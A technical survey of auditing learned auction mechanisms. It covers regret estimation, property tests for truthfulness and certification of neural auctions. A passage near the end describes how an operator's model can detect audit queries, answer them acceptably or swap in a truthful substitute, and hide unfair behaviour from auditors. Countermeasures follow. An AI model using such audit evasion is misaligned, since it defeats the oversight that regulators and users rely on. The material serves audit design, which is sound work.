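The history test is good at detecting when an operator uses a bidder's own bids to worsen that bidder's later terms. But an operator with a hidden revenue objective has other options. It can set a high reserve and keep it there, which no test in this section will detect. It can also set each bidder's reserve based on rivals' bids, as in the design by Kanoria and Nazerzadeh that takes half of the bidders' surplus while keeping honest bidding safe.

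Two bidders working together could detect the second method. One would change its bids by bucket for a day, and the other would check whether its own surplus later changed in the same buckets. Changing bids would not reveal the fixed reserve, because the reserve doesn't respond to anyone's bids.

Some reserves respond only rarely to a bidder's own bids. In one design by Kanoria and Nazerzadeh, the reserve stays at its starting level until a bid exceeds a set threshold, and then rises permanently. A bidder that changes its bids by 10% may never reach the threshold. If it crossed the threshold before the test began, the reserve has already risen and no longer responds to its bids.

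A large pool of bidders also makes the effect hard to detect. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Empirical Revenue Maximization Algorithm with Endogenous Sampling* proves, for several kinds of distribution, that changing a fixed number of bids has less and less influence on a learned reserve as the sample grows. In the random-split example, raising half the bids by 20% moved the reserve from 0.5 to 0.545. If the bidder supplied only 1% of the bids and raised them all by 20%, the reserve would rise to 0.5008. The bidder could hardly measure that change, although the reserve might still be taking half the bidder's surplus.

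Sellers can deliberately design reserve prices that respond only weakly to a bidder's bids. In *Revenue-Incentive Tradeoffs in Dynamic Reserve Pricing*, Deng, Lahaie and colleagues use the 2020 metric to design reserves that raise revenue while limiting the incentive to shade bids. Their policies borrow from the exponential mechanism, a data privacy technique that picks an option at random, favoring better ones, so that no single record has much influence on the choice. This makes honest bidding safer, but it also leaves bidders with a weaker response to detect.

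The opposite error is also possible. Suppose an advertiser bids 20% more on one website for a day. Its rivals win less there, have money left over, and bid more the next day. The advertiser's surplus then falls, and the history test gives a negative result even though the seller did nothing. The advertiser's own budget can also distort the experiment, because higher bids in one bucket may use up money it would have spent in another. *Randomization and The Pernicious Effects of Limited Budgets on Auction Experiments* (2016) discusses splitting the budget among the arms of an experiment. This stops the arms from competing for the same money, but it does not stop rivals from reacting.

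All these tests assume that the bidder picks its own bids and wants the most value after payment, but many advertisers give a bidding tool a budget or a target return and let it pick the bids. An advertiser could vary the target by bucket, but the tool might compensate by bidding less elsewhere. If the platform runs the tool, as Google Ads does for AdX, the advertiser may not even know which bid reached the auction. It would have to test the tool and the auction together by changing the targets and measuring what it gets for its money. A bad result would show that the tool or the auction works against the advertiser, but not which one.

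Much of this research came from companies that run ad auctions. Deng had a Google fellowship and did two summer internships at Google Research, and Feng worked on the regret paper as an intern at Facebook, where both co-authors worked. Through Google, Deng had access to real bids that outsiders rarely get. But Google was also experimenting with the kind of pricing that such tests are meant to detect. It told publishers it was trying "optimized pricing" to help them set price floors, because the gap between what buyers bid and what they paid was often more than 50%. Deng states that the simulated auctions do not represent the exchange's real rules, so the published results don't show whether Google's exchange would have passed.

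## Why searches for profitable misreports understate the problem

Regret estimates for neural auctions can be far too low, even though a designer can test millions of false bids by computer. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, January 2026) rechecked four well-known designs and found that the usual measurements were far too low for three of them, in the worst case by a factor of more than 400.

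### How the search works

Designers measure regret with a search like the one in RegretNet's training. For each bidder in a test auction, it draws $L$ random starting bids and takes $R$ steps from each:

$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + \gamma\,\nabla_{b_i}\,u_i\big(v_i; (b_i, v_{-i})\big).$$

With several items, $b_i$ is a list with one bid per item. The gradient $\nabla$ is the slope of utility with respect to each bid, and the learning rate $\gamma$ sets the step size. The search keeps the final bid with the highest utility. Designers average that bid's gain over honest bidding across bidders and thousands of test auctions, and report the result as regret.

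The bidder could have made any bid that the search tries, so the gain from the best one can't exceed the true regret. But it can fall short by any amount. In the earlier first-price example, a bidder values the item at 15 and its highest rival bids 12, so the regret from honest bidding is just under 3. Any starting bid below 12 loses, and so do the bids right next to it, so the slope of the bidder's payoff is zero and the search never moves. If starting bids are spread evenly from 0 to 20, this happens 60% of the time.

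A starting bid of 14 wins, and following the slope lowers it toward 12. With a learning rate of 0.001, 300 steps lower it only to 13.7, for a gain of 1.3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the bid drops below 12 after about 20 steps, loses, and stays below 12, so a search that compares only final bids finds no gain. Neural auctions usually respond more smoothly to bids, but utility can still have many peaks, and a search can easily end at a low one.

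### Four models, four sets of settings

One of the four designs is RegretNet. Another is ALGnet, which Rahme, Jelassi and Weinberg introduced in *Auction learning as a two-player game* (2020). It trains a second network to propose misreports, so training doesn't require a new search for every auction. *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (Ivanov, Safiulin and colleagues, 2022) presented RegretFormer, which uses attention layers, a component of modern language models, and lets the designer set a regret budget as a share of revenue. CITransNet, from *A Context-Integrated Transformer-Based Neural Network for Auction Design* (2022), also uses information about the bidders and items.

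Each design came with its own search settings for measuring regret:

| Model | Learning rate | Starting bids | Steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RegretNet | 0.1 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| ALGnet | 0.001 | 300 | 300 |
| RegretFormer | 0.1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| CITransNet | 0.001 | 100 | 200 |

You and colleagues measured the regret of three of the models under each other's settings, in auctions with three bidders, ten items and values spread evenly from 0 to 1. (They tested CITransNet separately, because it uses a different distribution of values.)

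| Model tested | RegretNet's settings | ALGnet's settings | RegretFormer's settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RegretNet | 0.00162 | 0.00040 | 0.00155 |
| ALGnet | 0.00478 | 0.00156 | 0.00389 |
| RegretFormer | 0.01059 | 0.14402 | 0.00517 |

ALGnet's measured regret triples when the search uses RegretNet's settings instead of ALGnet's own, and RegretFormer's rises 28-fold under ALGnet's settings. No settings are best for every model. Compared with RegretNet's much larger search, a search with ALGnet's settings finds only a quarter as much regret in RegretNet but almost 14 times as much in RegretFormer. Since every figure is a lower bound on the true regret, an auditor can run several different searches and keep the largest result.

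### How long a search has to run

More computing time improves the search, up to a point. The table shows how ALGnet's measured regret changed when You and colleagues increased the number of starting bids and steps, again with ten items.

| Starting bids | Steps | Regret, three bidders | Hours | Regret, five bidders | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 100 | 0.00014 | 0.6 | 0.00015 | 3.0 |
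| 300 | 300 | 0.00156 | 2.0 | 0.00261 | 9.1 |
| 300 | 1,000 | 0.00463 | 6.3 | 0.00510 | 31.3 |
| 300 | 2,000 | 0.00467 | 13.9 | 0.00516 | 62.7 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.00478 | 47.6 | 0.00524 | 216.9 |

The number of search steps matters much more here than the number of starting bids. With three bidders, a search using ALGnet's usual 300 steps finds only a third of the regret that a 2,000-step search finds.

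The figure can stop rising before it reaches the true regret, because a plateau means only that more of the same search won't help. A search with RegretNet's settings is as thorough as the one in the last row of the table, but it found less than a tenth of the regret in RegretFormer that a search with ALGnet's settings found.

### A lower bound from lies about one item

The only sure way to find the best misreport is to try them all. If the auditor allows $Q$ possible bids per item, a bidder has $Q^m$ combinations of bids for $m$ items. You et al. used steps of 0.001, so $Q$ is about 1,000. Two items give a million combinations per bidder in each test auction, and checking them all took 25.5 hours with two bidders and 86 hours with five. Ten items give $10^{30}$ combinations, more than any computer could check.

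Lies about a single item are far easier to search. Let $r_{ij}$ be the most that bidder $i$ can gain by misreporting its value for item $j$ and being honest about everything else:

$$r_{ij} = \max_{b_{ij}}\; u_i\big(v_i; (b_{ij}, v_{i,-j}, v_{-i})\big) - u_i\big(v_i; v\big),$$

where $v_{i,-j}$ is the bidder's list of values without item $j$. True regret is the maximum gain over all misreports, and the misreports that change only item $j$ are some of those. A maximum over fewer options can't be higher, so true regret is at least $r_{ij}$ for every item, and therefore

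$$\text{rgt}_i \;\ge\; \max_j\, r_{ij}.$$

This takes $Q \times m$ trials per bidder, or 10,000 for ten items. With three bidders, the bound for ALGnet was 0.00217, compared with 0.00156 from the model's own search. So the original search had missed gains that a bidder could get by lying about one item. Computing the bound took about five minutes, while the search took two hours.

If a bidder gains a little from lying about each of several items, the largest gain from a single lie can be far below the true regret. You et al. therefore also add up the single-item gains $r_{ij}$. This sum is a useful approximation but not a bound, because one lie can change what another is worth. Suppose an auction takes 1 off a bidder's payment if its bid on either of two items is below some cutoff. The bidder gains 1 by lying about either item and still gains 1 by lying about both, so the sum of 2 is too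 high. If the discount instead requires both bids to be low, the bidder gains nothing by lying about only one item, so the sum is 0 although the true regret is 1.

The sum can't exceed $m$ times the true regret, because each term is at most the regret. Nothing limits how far the sum can fall below the true regret. For ALGnet with two bidders and two items, the sum was 0.00077, close to the exact value of 0.00072. With three bidders and ten items, it was 0.00628, about a third above the best estimate from other methods.

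### Choosing better starting points

The single-item searches also provide good places to begin a gradient search. In what You and colleagues call item-wise guided gradient refinement, each bidder's starting bids are:

- the best single-item lies for all the items, combined into one misreport
- each single-item lie alone, with honest bids on the other items ($m$ starting bids)
- the combined misreport with random noise added ($k$ starting bids)
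- the honest bid with random noise added ($k$ starting bids)
- purely random bids ($k$ starting bids)

For RegretNet and ALGnet, You and colleagues set $k$ to zero, which leaves 11 starting bids for ten items instead of 300 or 1,000. For RegretFormer, they needed $k = 80$, which gives 251 starting bids. The random starts guard against cases like the discount that requires two low bids, where the single-item searches find no profitable misreport.

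On ALGnet with two items, the refined estimates were within 0.00001 of those found by trying every combination. With five bidders and ten items, the method took 1.19 hours to find a regret of 0.00525, slightly more than the 216.9-hour search found.

| Model | Bidders and items | Regret, original settings | Regret, refined search | Revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RegretNet | 3 and 10 | 0.00162 | 0.00162 | 5.54 |
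| ALGnet | 3 and 10 | 0.00156 | 0.00473 | 5.55 |
| RegretFormer | 3 and 10 | 0.00517 | 0.36580 | 6.18 |
| RegretNet | 5 and 10 | 0.00472 | 0.00525 | 6.76 |
| ALGnet | 5 and 10 | 0.00248 | 0.00519 | 6.74 |
| RegretFormer, budget 0.1% | 2 and 2 | 0.00059 | 0.02165 | 0.902 |
| RegretFormer, budget 0.01% | 2 and 2 | 0.00004 | 0.01831 | 0.862 |

In the setting with three bidders and ten items, CITransNet's regret rose from 0.00024 to 0.00482. *A Context-Integrated Transformer-Based Neural Network for Auction Design* reports the regret only as "less than 0.001".

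The 0.366 figure for RegretFormer needs some caution because the retested network may have been worse than the original. You et al. measured a regret of 0.00517 with the original settings, while Ivanov et al. reported 0.00179 for the same kind of auction and the same budget. With two bidders and two items, the two teams' figures nearly agree (0.00059 and 0.00054), and the refined search still found 37 times as much regret.

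The last two rows of the table suggest why RegretFormer did so badly. Tightening the regret budget by a factor of ten cut the regret measured with the original settings by 93%, but cut the regret found by the refined search by only 15%. Training penalizes only the misreports that its own search finds, and RegretFormer's training search took just 50 steps. Training can therefore reduce the measured regret by making misreports harder to find instead of less profitable.

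Ivanov and colleagues tested for this problem by trying the best misreports found for one network on another. If RegretFormer's own search were weak, misreports found for RegretNet should have exposed more regret in RegretFormer than its own misreports did. They exposed no more, beyond ordinary variation. But the RegretNet misreports came from the same kind of weak search, aimed at a different network's flaws. The test can still catch some failures. In auctions of varying sizes, it showed that the search had missed much of the regret in another design, EquivariantNet, whose revenue was implausibly high.

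### What the regret is worth

These regret figures are tiny because values run from 0 to 1, and they are hard to compare with revenue because the papers average regret over bidders but add revenue up. With three bidders and ten items, RegretFormer's average bidder pays 2.06 per auction. A regret of 0.00517 is 0.25% of that, which most bidders would ignore. A regret of 0.366 is 18%. If the most an item could be worth were \$1, a bidder who always found the best lie would gain about \$5,000 per million auctions by the first figure and \$366,000 by the second. (For ALGnet, the corrected regret is still only 0.26% of what a bidder pays.)

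Few bidders could gain the full amount, because the best lie depends on the rivals' bids. A large advertiser with its own analysts, or a bidding agency with data from many clients, could get much closer than a small business that believes the auction is truthful. The small business would bid honestly and accept terms that its better-informed rivals avoid.

The operator benefits when bidders trust the low regret figure. If every bidder is honest, RegretFormer earns 6.18, well above the 5.31 that a separate Myerson auction for each item would earn. Sophisticated bidders may reduce this revenue by lying, but bidders who believe the regret figure keep paying. An operator with a hidden revenue objective therefore has a reason to prefer a weak search.

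How much of such revenue would survive if the auction had to be truthful? Rahme and colleagues use a result that answers this for a single bidder. The operator cuts every price by a fraction $\varepsilon$ and lets the bidder choose its favorite outcome from everything the original auction could have produced. Honest bidding is then optimal, as with any fixed menu. If the original revenue is $P$ and the regret is $R$, the new revenue is at least

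$$(1-\varepsilon)\left(P - \frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

because the price cut makes cheaper outcomes relatively less attractive and so limits how far the bidder moves toward them. The best choice is $\varepsilon = \sqrt{R/P}$, which guarantees

$$P^* = \big(\sqrt{P} - \sqrt{R}\big)^2.$$

An auction with revenue of 1.00 and regret of 0.01 has guaranteed revenue of 0.81, so regret equal to 1% of revenue can leave up to 19% of the revenue not guaranteed. If revenue rises to 1.01 and regret to 0.02, guaranteed revenue falls to 0.75.

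Rahme and colleagues propose $P^*$ as a score for comparing auctions, with $R$ as the total regret of all bidders, although it is an open problem whether the guarantee extends to several bidders. With three bidders and ten items, the original figures give RegretFormer a score of 5.58 and RegretNet 5.22. With the refined figures from the better search, RegretFormer's score drops to 2.07 while RegretNet's stays at 5.22, which reverses the ranking.

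### Who chooses the search

An operator that chooses the search settings largely determines the regret figure. For the same ALGnet auction, it could honestly report a regret of 0.00014 or 0.00478, depending on the search it ran. If a regulator required regret below 0.001 without specifying the search, the operator could comply by using the settings that produced the lower figure.

Researchers with no reason to hide anything also use limited searches. *Diffusion-Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads* (2026) reports that an advertiser's relative regret stays below 4%. The test tried bids in steps of 0.05 and held the rival's bid at 0.3, so it could not detect a profitable lie against a rival who bid 0.6. It also averaged the auction's random outcomes over only five trials. A search guarantees a lower bound on regret only if the utilities are exact. If they are noisy, a lie may look best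 by chance, and the estimate can be too high as well as too low.

*Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms*, the white-box study of CITransNet, acknowledges that the regret a search finds can't exceed true regret. Its own search uses 20 starting bids and 200 steps with a learning rate of 0.001, repeated three times. Its optimizer, Adam, moves a bid by roughly the learning rate at each step, so 200 steps cover about a fifth of the range from 0 to 1. The study changed 165 internal features one at a time and found that strengthening 26 of them significantly increased measured regret, while strengthening 17 reduced it. Using the same starting bids throughout makes the comparison fairer, but a feature that seems to reduce regret may only make profitable misreports harder for this search to find.

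The search is harder for an outsider than for the operator because an outsider without the network's weights has to estimate slopes by changing one bid at a time. With ten items, each step takes 11 queries, so RegretNet's settings would require 22 million queries for one bidder in one test auction. The single-item bound doesn't use slopes and needs only 10,000 queries, so it is the more practical check for outsiders.

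No search can prove that regret is low. That would take formal certification, which works from the network itself and is still difficult for large auctions. But a regulator or a journal could make reported figures much harder to understate by requiring at least:

- the distribution of values, the number of test auctions, and revenue and regret in the same units, with the highest regrets reported as well as the average
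- the number of starting bids and steps, the learning rate, and the results of doubling the starting bids and the steps
- the single-item lower bound, which no reported regret should fall below
- the result of at least one search designed by someone other than the operator, with the highest figure from any search as the headline
- the best misreport found in each test auction

Anyone who can query the auction can use the published misreports to verify a claimed gain by comparing the honest bid with the false one. They can also use the misreports as starting points for a better search.

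## How many queries a black-box audit needs, and what it still misses

A search for profitable misreports can never confirm that an auction is truthful, so an auditor who wants guarantees for both passing and failing an auction has to settle for an easier question. In this approach, called property testing, a tester must accept every object that has a given property and usually reject any object that is far from all those that have it. It may accept or reject objects in between.

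Milionis and Pires apply this to auctions in which $n$ bidders each bid a whole number from 0 to $m$. A bid profile lists one bid from each bidder. A mechanism is $\epsilon$-far from truthful if making it truthful would require changing its outcome on at least an $\epsilon$ fraction of all profiles. The tester always accepts a truthful mechanism and rejects an $\epsilon$-far one with probability at least 2/3, which the auditor can raise by repeating the test.

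The easier question takes far fewer queries to answer. Ten bidders with eight possible bids each can produce $8^{10} = 2^{30}$ bid profiles, or about 1.07 billion. If the operator rigged only one of them, an auditor who queried 537 million different profiles would have only an even chance of finding it.

### Looking for a fall along a line

Milionis and Pires build their test on Myerson's condition for allocations. They divide the mechanism into lines. A line fixes one bidder and all its rivals' bids, and lists what that bidder receives at each of its own possible bids. The allocation meets the condition if no line ever falls. The test repeats three steps:

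1. Choose a bidder and its rivals' bids at random.
2. Choose a lower and a higher bid for that bidder.
3. Query the mechanism at both, and reject it if the higher bid receives less.

In the second step, checking only neighboring bids can miss most of the problem. Suppose that on one line the item goes to the four lowest of eight bids and not to the four highest. Half of the outcomes are wrong, but only one of the seven pairs of neighboring bids shows a fall. Checking only distant pairs fails too. If the auction sells up to seven units and the outcomes on a line are 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, 7, 6, half of them are wrong, but all the falls are between neighbors. Milionis and Pires use a known mixture of short and long distances. They number the possible bids from 1 upward and allow a pair if the distance between its two bids is at most the largest power of two that divides either bid's number. With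 eight bids, this allows 17 of the 28 pairs.

If a mechanism is $\epsilon$-far from any truthful allocation, the average line needs changes to at least a share $\epsilon/n$ of its outcomes. The division by $n$ allows for an operator that cheats only one bidder, so that everyone else's lines look fine. A random pair then exposes a faulty line with a probability proportional to the share of wrong outcomes on it, divided by $\log m$. The number of queries is therefore of the order

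$$\frac{n \log m}{\epsilon}.$$

This formula leaves out a constant, which can be worked out by hand for eight bids. A line can always be repaired by changing the outcome at every bid that belongs to a falling pair. Each pair contains two bids, so if $k$ of the eight outcomes need changing, at least $k/2$ of the 17 pairs are falling. With ten bidders and $\epsilon = 0.01$, each random pair has at least a 1 in 4,250 chance of exposing the mechanism. Testing about 12,700 pairs, which takes about 25,000 queries, gives a 95% chance of catching it.

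An auditor could also query whole lines, which requires about 3,000 of them for the same 95% chance. The table compares the two methods.

| Possible bids per bidder | Bid profiles | Queries, random pairs | Queries, whole lines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | $2^{30}$ | 25,000 | 24,000 |
| 1,024 | $2^{100}$ | 108,000 | 3.1 million |

Using random pairs saves queries only when bids are finely divided. With either method, doubling the number of bidders doubles the queries, although the number of bid profiles grows exponentially. Anyone with access can verify a rejection by repeating the two queries that showed the fall.

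### Why no shortcut exists

Milionis and Pires prove that any test needs on the order of $n/\epsilon$ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The argument uses auctions with only two possible bids, low and high. An edge joins two bid profiles that differ in one bidder's bid, and it is violating if that bidder is served when it bids low but not when it bids high. Suppose an auditor has not queried both ends of any violating edge. Its answers are then consistent with a mechanism that serves exactly the high bidders at every unqueried profile. In that mechanism, no edge with an unqueried end is violating, because the bidder is served at the high end if that end is unqueried, and is not served at the low end if that end is unqueried. The answers therefore fit a truthful allocation, so a tester that never accuses an honest operator has to accept.

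Suppose the operator cheats one randomly chosen bidder by serving it only when it bids low. A set of $q$ queries can contain edges for at most $q-1$ different bidders. With ten bidders, a test that fixes its queries in advance therefore needs at least eight queries for a two-thirds chance of covering the cheated bidder. If the operator cheats that bidder on only a small share of its edges, the auditor needs many more. The $q$ queries contain at most $q \log_2 q$ edges. With $n$ bidders, on average about one in $n$ of these edges concerns the cheated bidder, and only a share proportional to $\epsilon$ of those is rigged, so $q \log q$ must be at least on the order of $n/\epsilon$. Choosing each query in light of earlier answers doesn't help, because the honest and rigged mechanisms in the proof both answer as if by coin flips until the auditor has queried both ends of a rigged edge. Tolerating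 some false accusations doesn't help either.

The result describes how the number of queries needed grows, but it doesn't give a usable minimum. For ten bidders and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the constant in the proof gives a lower bound of less than one query.

Testing whether a single yes-or-no output rises with all $n$ inputs, as it should, takes fewer queries, about $\sqrt{n}/\epsilon^2$. An auction has a separate output for each bidder, and the test checks only how that output changes with the bidder's own bid. For example, suppose an allocation serves both of two bidders when both bid low, neither when both bid high, and only the high bidder otherwise. It passes the test because neither bidder can lose by raising its own bid alone, even though both lose when they raise their bids together.

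### Checking the payments too

A first-price auction passes the allocation test. Feng and colleagues mention a practice that also passes, in which a publisher sets the reserve price at, say, half the highest bid. If the top rival bid is 4, a winner who bids 6 pays 4, but a winner who bids 10 pays 5. An auditor has to look at payments to notice that the price depends on the winner's own bid.

With whole-number bids, truthfulness fixes the price only to within one step. If a bidder starts winning at a bid of 5, its price can be anything from 4 to 5, but it has to be the same for every winning bid. For a single item, Milionis and Pires test a line as follows:

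- Find the lowest winning bid by binary search, which halves the range of candidates with each query.
- Check that the price there is within the allowed range.
- Predict the rest of the line: every lower bid loses and pays nothing, and every higher bid wins at the same price.
- Query some random bids and reject the mechanism if any answer differs from the prediction.

The prediction is exact if the line is truthful. The predicted line is itself truthful, so a line that is far from truthful must differ from it at many bids.

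The auditor doesn't know whether a few lines are badly wrong or many are slightly wrong, so the full test checks many lines briefly and a few lines closely. For a single item, it still needs on the order of $n/\epsilon$ queries, apart from logarithmic factors. When a bidder can receive many different amounts, the test needs more queries because it has to search for a threshold at each amount. Milionis and Pires have a second test that avoids the extra queries, but its computing time grows exponentially with the number of possible bids. They leave open whether a test can keep both the number of queries and the computing time low. In the example with eight bids, the auditor needs neither test, because the 24,000 queries for whole lines reveal wrong payments as well as wrong allocations.

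The payment test can also handle unevenly spread bids. If ten bidders always bid in the upper half of the scale, every live auction falls within about 0.1% of the possible profiles. An operator could rig all of them and still be well within $\epsilon = 0.01$ when every profile counts equally. Milionis and Pires therefore measure $\epsilon$ under whatever distribution real bids follow. This version requires the auditor to hold the rivals' bids fixed and draw a realistic bid for the remaining bidder. That is easy if bidders bid independently, because any of the bidder's past bids will do. Otherwise, the auditor needs a statistical model of how bids depend on one another, since the same combination of rival bids may never appear twice in the logs.

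### How much a lie would earn

The share of wrong outcomes is a poor guide to how much bidders could gain by lying. For example, a second-price auction with ten bidders and 1,024 possible bids might have a fault that makes a bid of exactly 3 always win and pay nothing. Fewer than 1% of profiles contain a 3, and correcting the outcomes for those would make the auction truthful, so a test with $\epsilon = 0.01$ doesn't have to reject it. But in nearly all the other profiles, every bidder could gain by bidding 3. Conversely, if the operator moves each price 0.1% of the way from the second-highest bid to the winner's own bid, almost every outcome is wrong, but no bidder can gain much by lying. Milionis and Pires say their results don't carry over to tests of how much a bidder could gain.

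An estimate of the gain itself comes from Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019), in *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility*. They ask how much any bidder, whatever its true value, could gain on average from its best false bid if its rivals bid honestly. The auditor needs $N$ samples of the rivals' values and a grid of possible values and bids. For each true value $v$ and false bid $b$ on the grid, the auditor averages the gain from lying over the samples, and then takes the largest average:

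$$\hat\gamma = \max_{v,\,b\,\in\,\text{grid}}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big[u_i\big(v; (b, v_{-i}^{(j)})\big) - u_i\big(v; (v, v_{-i}^{(j)})\big)\Big].$$

A grid search can miss the best lie when it falls between two grid points. In one of the paper's examples, a bidder in a first-price auction values the item at 1, and the auditor tries bids of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If the four sampled rival bids are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the best bid on the grid gains 0.25, reasonably close to the true maximum of 0.3. If the rival bids are all between 0.775 and 0.85, a bid just above 0.85 gains almost 0.15, but the grid finds no gain because bids of 0.75 or less always lose and a bid of 1 leaves no surplus.

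Balcan and colleagues therefore require the points at which a bidder's utility jumps to be spread out. Let $w$ be the grid spacing, $k$ the largest number of samples with a jump within $w$ of any one bid, and $L$ the steepest slope between jumps. Let $c$ measure the complexity of the utility functions (it is 2 for a first-price auction of one item). With probability $1-2\delta$, the true maximum gain is at most $\hat\gamma$ plus

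$$4Lw + \frac{8k}{N} + 2\sqrt{\frac{2c}{N}\ln\frac{eN}{c}} + 2\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}}.$$

In a first-price auction with ten bidders and values spread evenly from 0 to 1, a bidder with a value of 1 does best by bidding 0.9, which gains 0.039 on average against honest rivals. With 10,000 samples and 95% confidence, the allowance is about 0.16, four times that gain. A million samples and a grid spacing of 0.00001 reduce the allowance to about 0.02. The actual error would usually be much smaller, but the auditor could guarantee only that no bidder gains more than about 0.06.

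A black-box auditor would also have to enter every grid bid against every sample, which takes 100 billion queries in this case. The method is much more practical for someone who knows the rules and can run them on their own computer. Knowing the format also helps in calculating the allowance, because $k$, $L$ and $c$ depend on it. Balcan and colleagues derive these values for first-price auctions, generalized second-price auctions and several other standard formats, but not for neural networks. An outsider who queries an unknown network can therefore calculate $\hat\gamma$ but has no ready-made allowance to add to it.

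The method can handle bidders who want bundles, but the allowance grows steeply with the number of items. For a first-price auction of $\ell$ items, it contains a factor of $(n+1)^{2\ell}$, which exceeds 200 million with ten bidders and four items. Because the estimate averages over rivals, it can miss a lie that pays well only against a rare combination of rival bids. Balcan and colleagues don't try to estimate the worst case, which no number of samples can reveal.

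### What a passed test leaves open

Money is often concentrated in a few auctions. Suppose 0.5% of auctions bring in 30% of a platform's revenue. If the operator rigs only those auctions, its rule is at most 0.005 away from truthful, so a test with $\epsilon = 0.01$ may not catch it. The auditor can reduce this problem by drawing profiles in proportion to the money spent in them, so that $\epsilon$ measures a share of spending. The payment test still works with this sampling if the auditor can draw realistic bids while holding the rivals' bids fixed.

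The theory is also limited to bidders whose interests a single number can describe, which excludes the airlines that wanted particular pairs of airport slots. It assumes that the same bids always produce the same outcome. In an auction that sometimes swaps ads at random, a higher bid can receive a worse position, so the auditor would have to repeat each query and compare averages. The test also doesn't show whether today's bids affect tomorrow's prices, and a truthful auction with a high reserve price always passes it.

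Even an approximate test limits what an operator can do if $\epsilon$ is small. If a mechanism passes with $\epsilon = 0.01$ at 95% confidence, the operator has probably rigged the outcome at fewer than 1% of profiles. A scheme that moves every price toward the winner's own bid is wrong almost everywhere, so a payment test would catch it within a few lines. The limit is meaningful when profiles are weighted by spending, because an operator that wants substantially more revenue has to change prices where bidders spend the most. But it only limits how often the operator can alter outcomes, and bidders could still profit from lying much more often than that, as the auction with the free bid of 3 shows.

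The practical obstacle is that the tester has to set every bidder's bid, while a real participant sets only its own and usually can't see the others. Unless all the bidders cooperate, the auditor needs a test interface or a simulator, which only the operator can provide.

### When the audited rules are not the live rules

An operator that builds a separate interface for auditors knows which queries come from them. *Fade to grey* (Le Merrer and Tredan, 2026) argues that research on AI audits has mostly ignored this problem by assuming truthful answers, although the auditor and the operator have opposed interests. It compares the problem to the diesel scandal, in which a carmaker's vehicles detected emissions tests and polluted less during them. A large model can give acceptable answers to any limited set of queries and pursue the operator's goal in answering all others.

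Le Merrer and Tredan advise assuming as little as possible about the system. Knowing more, such as the type of model, lets an auditor use fewer queries. But each assumption gives the operator something to misrepresent, so they want outside checks on whatever an operator discloses, for instance through legal powers to inspect data on its servers.

An operator may need to change very few answers to pass the audit. In the example with ten bidders and eight bids, a mechanism that is just $\epsilon$-far could show as few as three falls, on average, in the whole test. An operator that spotted them could pass by changing about three answers out of 25,000. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, find fairness audits just as easy to cheat. With 400 queries divided equally between two groups, a company can hide one percentage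 point of excess gap between the groups' approval rates by changing two answers. They also cite a Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads in its public ad library, then ran the same searches and deleted what it found.

One defense is to include some queries whose true answers the auditor already knows. If the operator changes $a$ of $Q$ answers and can't recognize the $k$ known ones, the chance of catching it is

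$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{a}{Q}\right)^{k}.$$

If the operator changes three of 25,000 answers, an auditor who already knows the true answers to 100 of the queries has only a 1.2% chance of catching a change, and one who knows 1,000 has an 11% chance. Godinot and colleagues therefore make the operator answer a much larger set of queries and use cryptography to hide which answers the auditor retrieves. The operator then has to falsify many more answers to be confident of passing, which makes it more likely to change one the auditor knows. They prove this for fairness tests of yes-or-no decisions, but not for auctions.

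Even if the auditor hides the queries, an operator can answer all of them with a separate, truthful mechanism. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor with only the audit interface can't detect this substitution if the substitute passes the test. The paper proposes comparing the interface with an independent record of what the live system does. For an auction, the auditor would enter bids from live auctions in the interface and check that the winners and prices match.

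Some mismatches are innocent, for example because the platform has updated its click predictions in the meantime. Suppose an honest operator's answers differ from the live results in 2% of auctions, and a dishonest operator runs different rules in another 5%. In 200 comparisons, the auditor expects 4 mismatches from the honest operator and about 14 from the dishonest one. If the auditor flags any operator with eight or more mismatches, it falsely accuses an honest operator 5% of the time and catches the dishonest one 97% of the time.

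The 2% figure must not come from the operator, because Garcia Bourrée and colleagues show that an operator who can influence the expected rate of mismatches can set it high enough to cover the manipulation. They tested their method on a simulated company whose model predicted high incomes far more often for men than for women, and which changed its answers to auditors to hide this. The auditor could match the two sources only by guessing each person's gender from their first name, which worked 94% of the time. With 127 comparisons, the auditor detected the manipulation 70% of the time.

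The operator's logs alone aren't independent records of an auction, but an auditor can check them against bidders' records of their bids, wins and payments, and then replay the logs through the interface. It can also place its own bids through ordinary advertising accounts that the operator can't link to a regulator. Because a false bid in the logs looks like a real one, the auditor also has to trace the bids that set prices back to real buyers. If the operator retrains its mechanism every night, the auditor has to repeat the comparison on dates that the operator can't predict.

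## Audits with access to the network, the training data and the objective

An auditor who has a network's weights can use a solver to find the most profitable lie instead of searching by trial and error. This is possible because the network is a long calculation with known constants, and the auditor can give the whole calculation to the solver. *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (Curry, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to do this for learned auctions.

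### Turning a network into equations

Much of a network like RegretNet consists of weighted sums, each followed by a simple switch called a ReLU. The switch passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Solvers handle weighted sums easily, and they can represent the switch exactly with one yes-or-no variable, $\delta$. If a number $z$ between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$ goes in and $x$ comes out, the constraints are

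$$x \ge 0, \qquad x \ge z, \qquad x \le u\,\delta, \qquad x \le z - l\,(1-\delta).$$

When $\delta = 1$, the second and fourth constraints force $x = z$. When $\delta = 0$, the first and third force $x = 0$. The solver searches for the bid that gives one bidder the highest utility while satisfying these constraints for every switch in the network. It rules out whole ranges of bids at once, so when it finishes, it has proved that no other bid would give this bidder higher utility against these rival bids. In the published version, Curry and colleagues note that this proof depends on the solver correctly reporting that it has found the global optimum.

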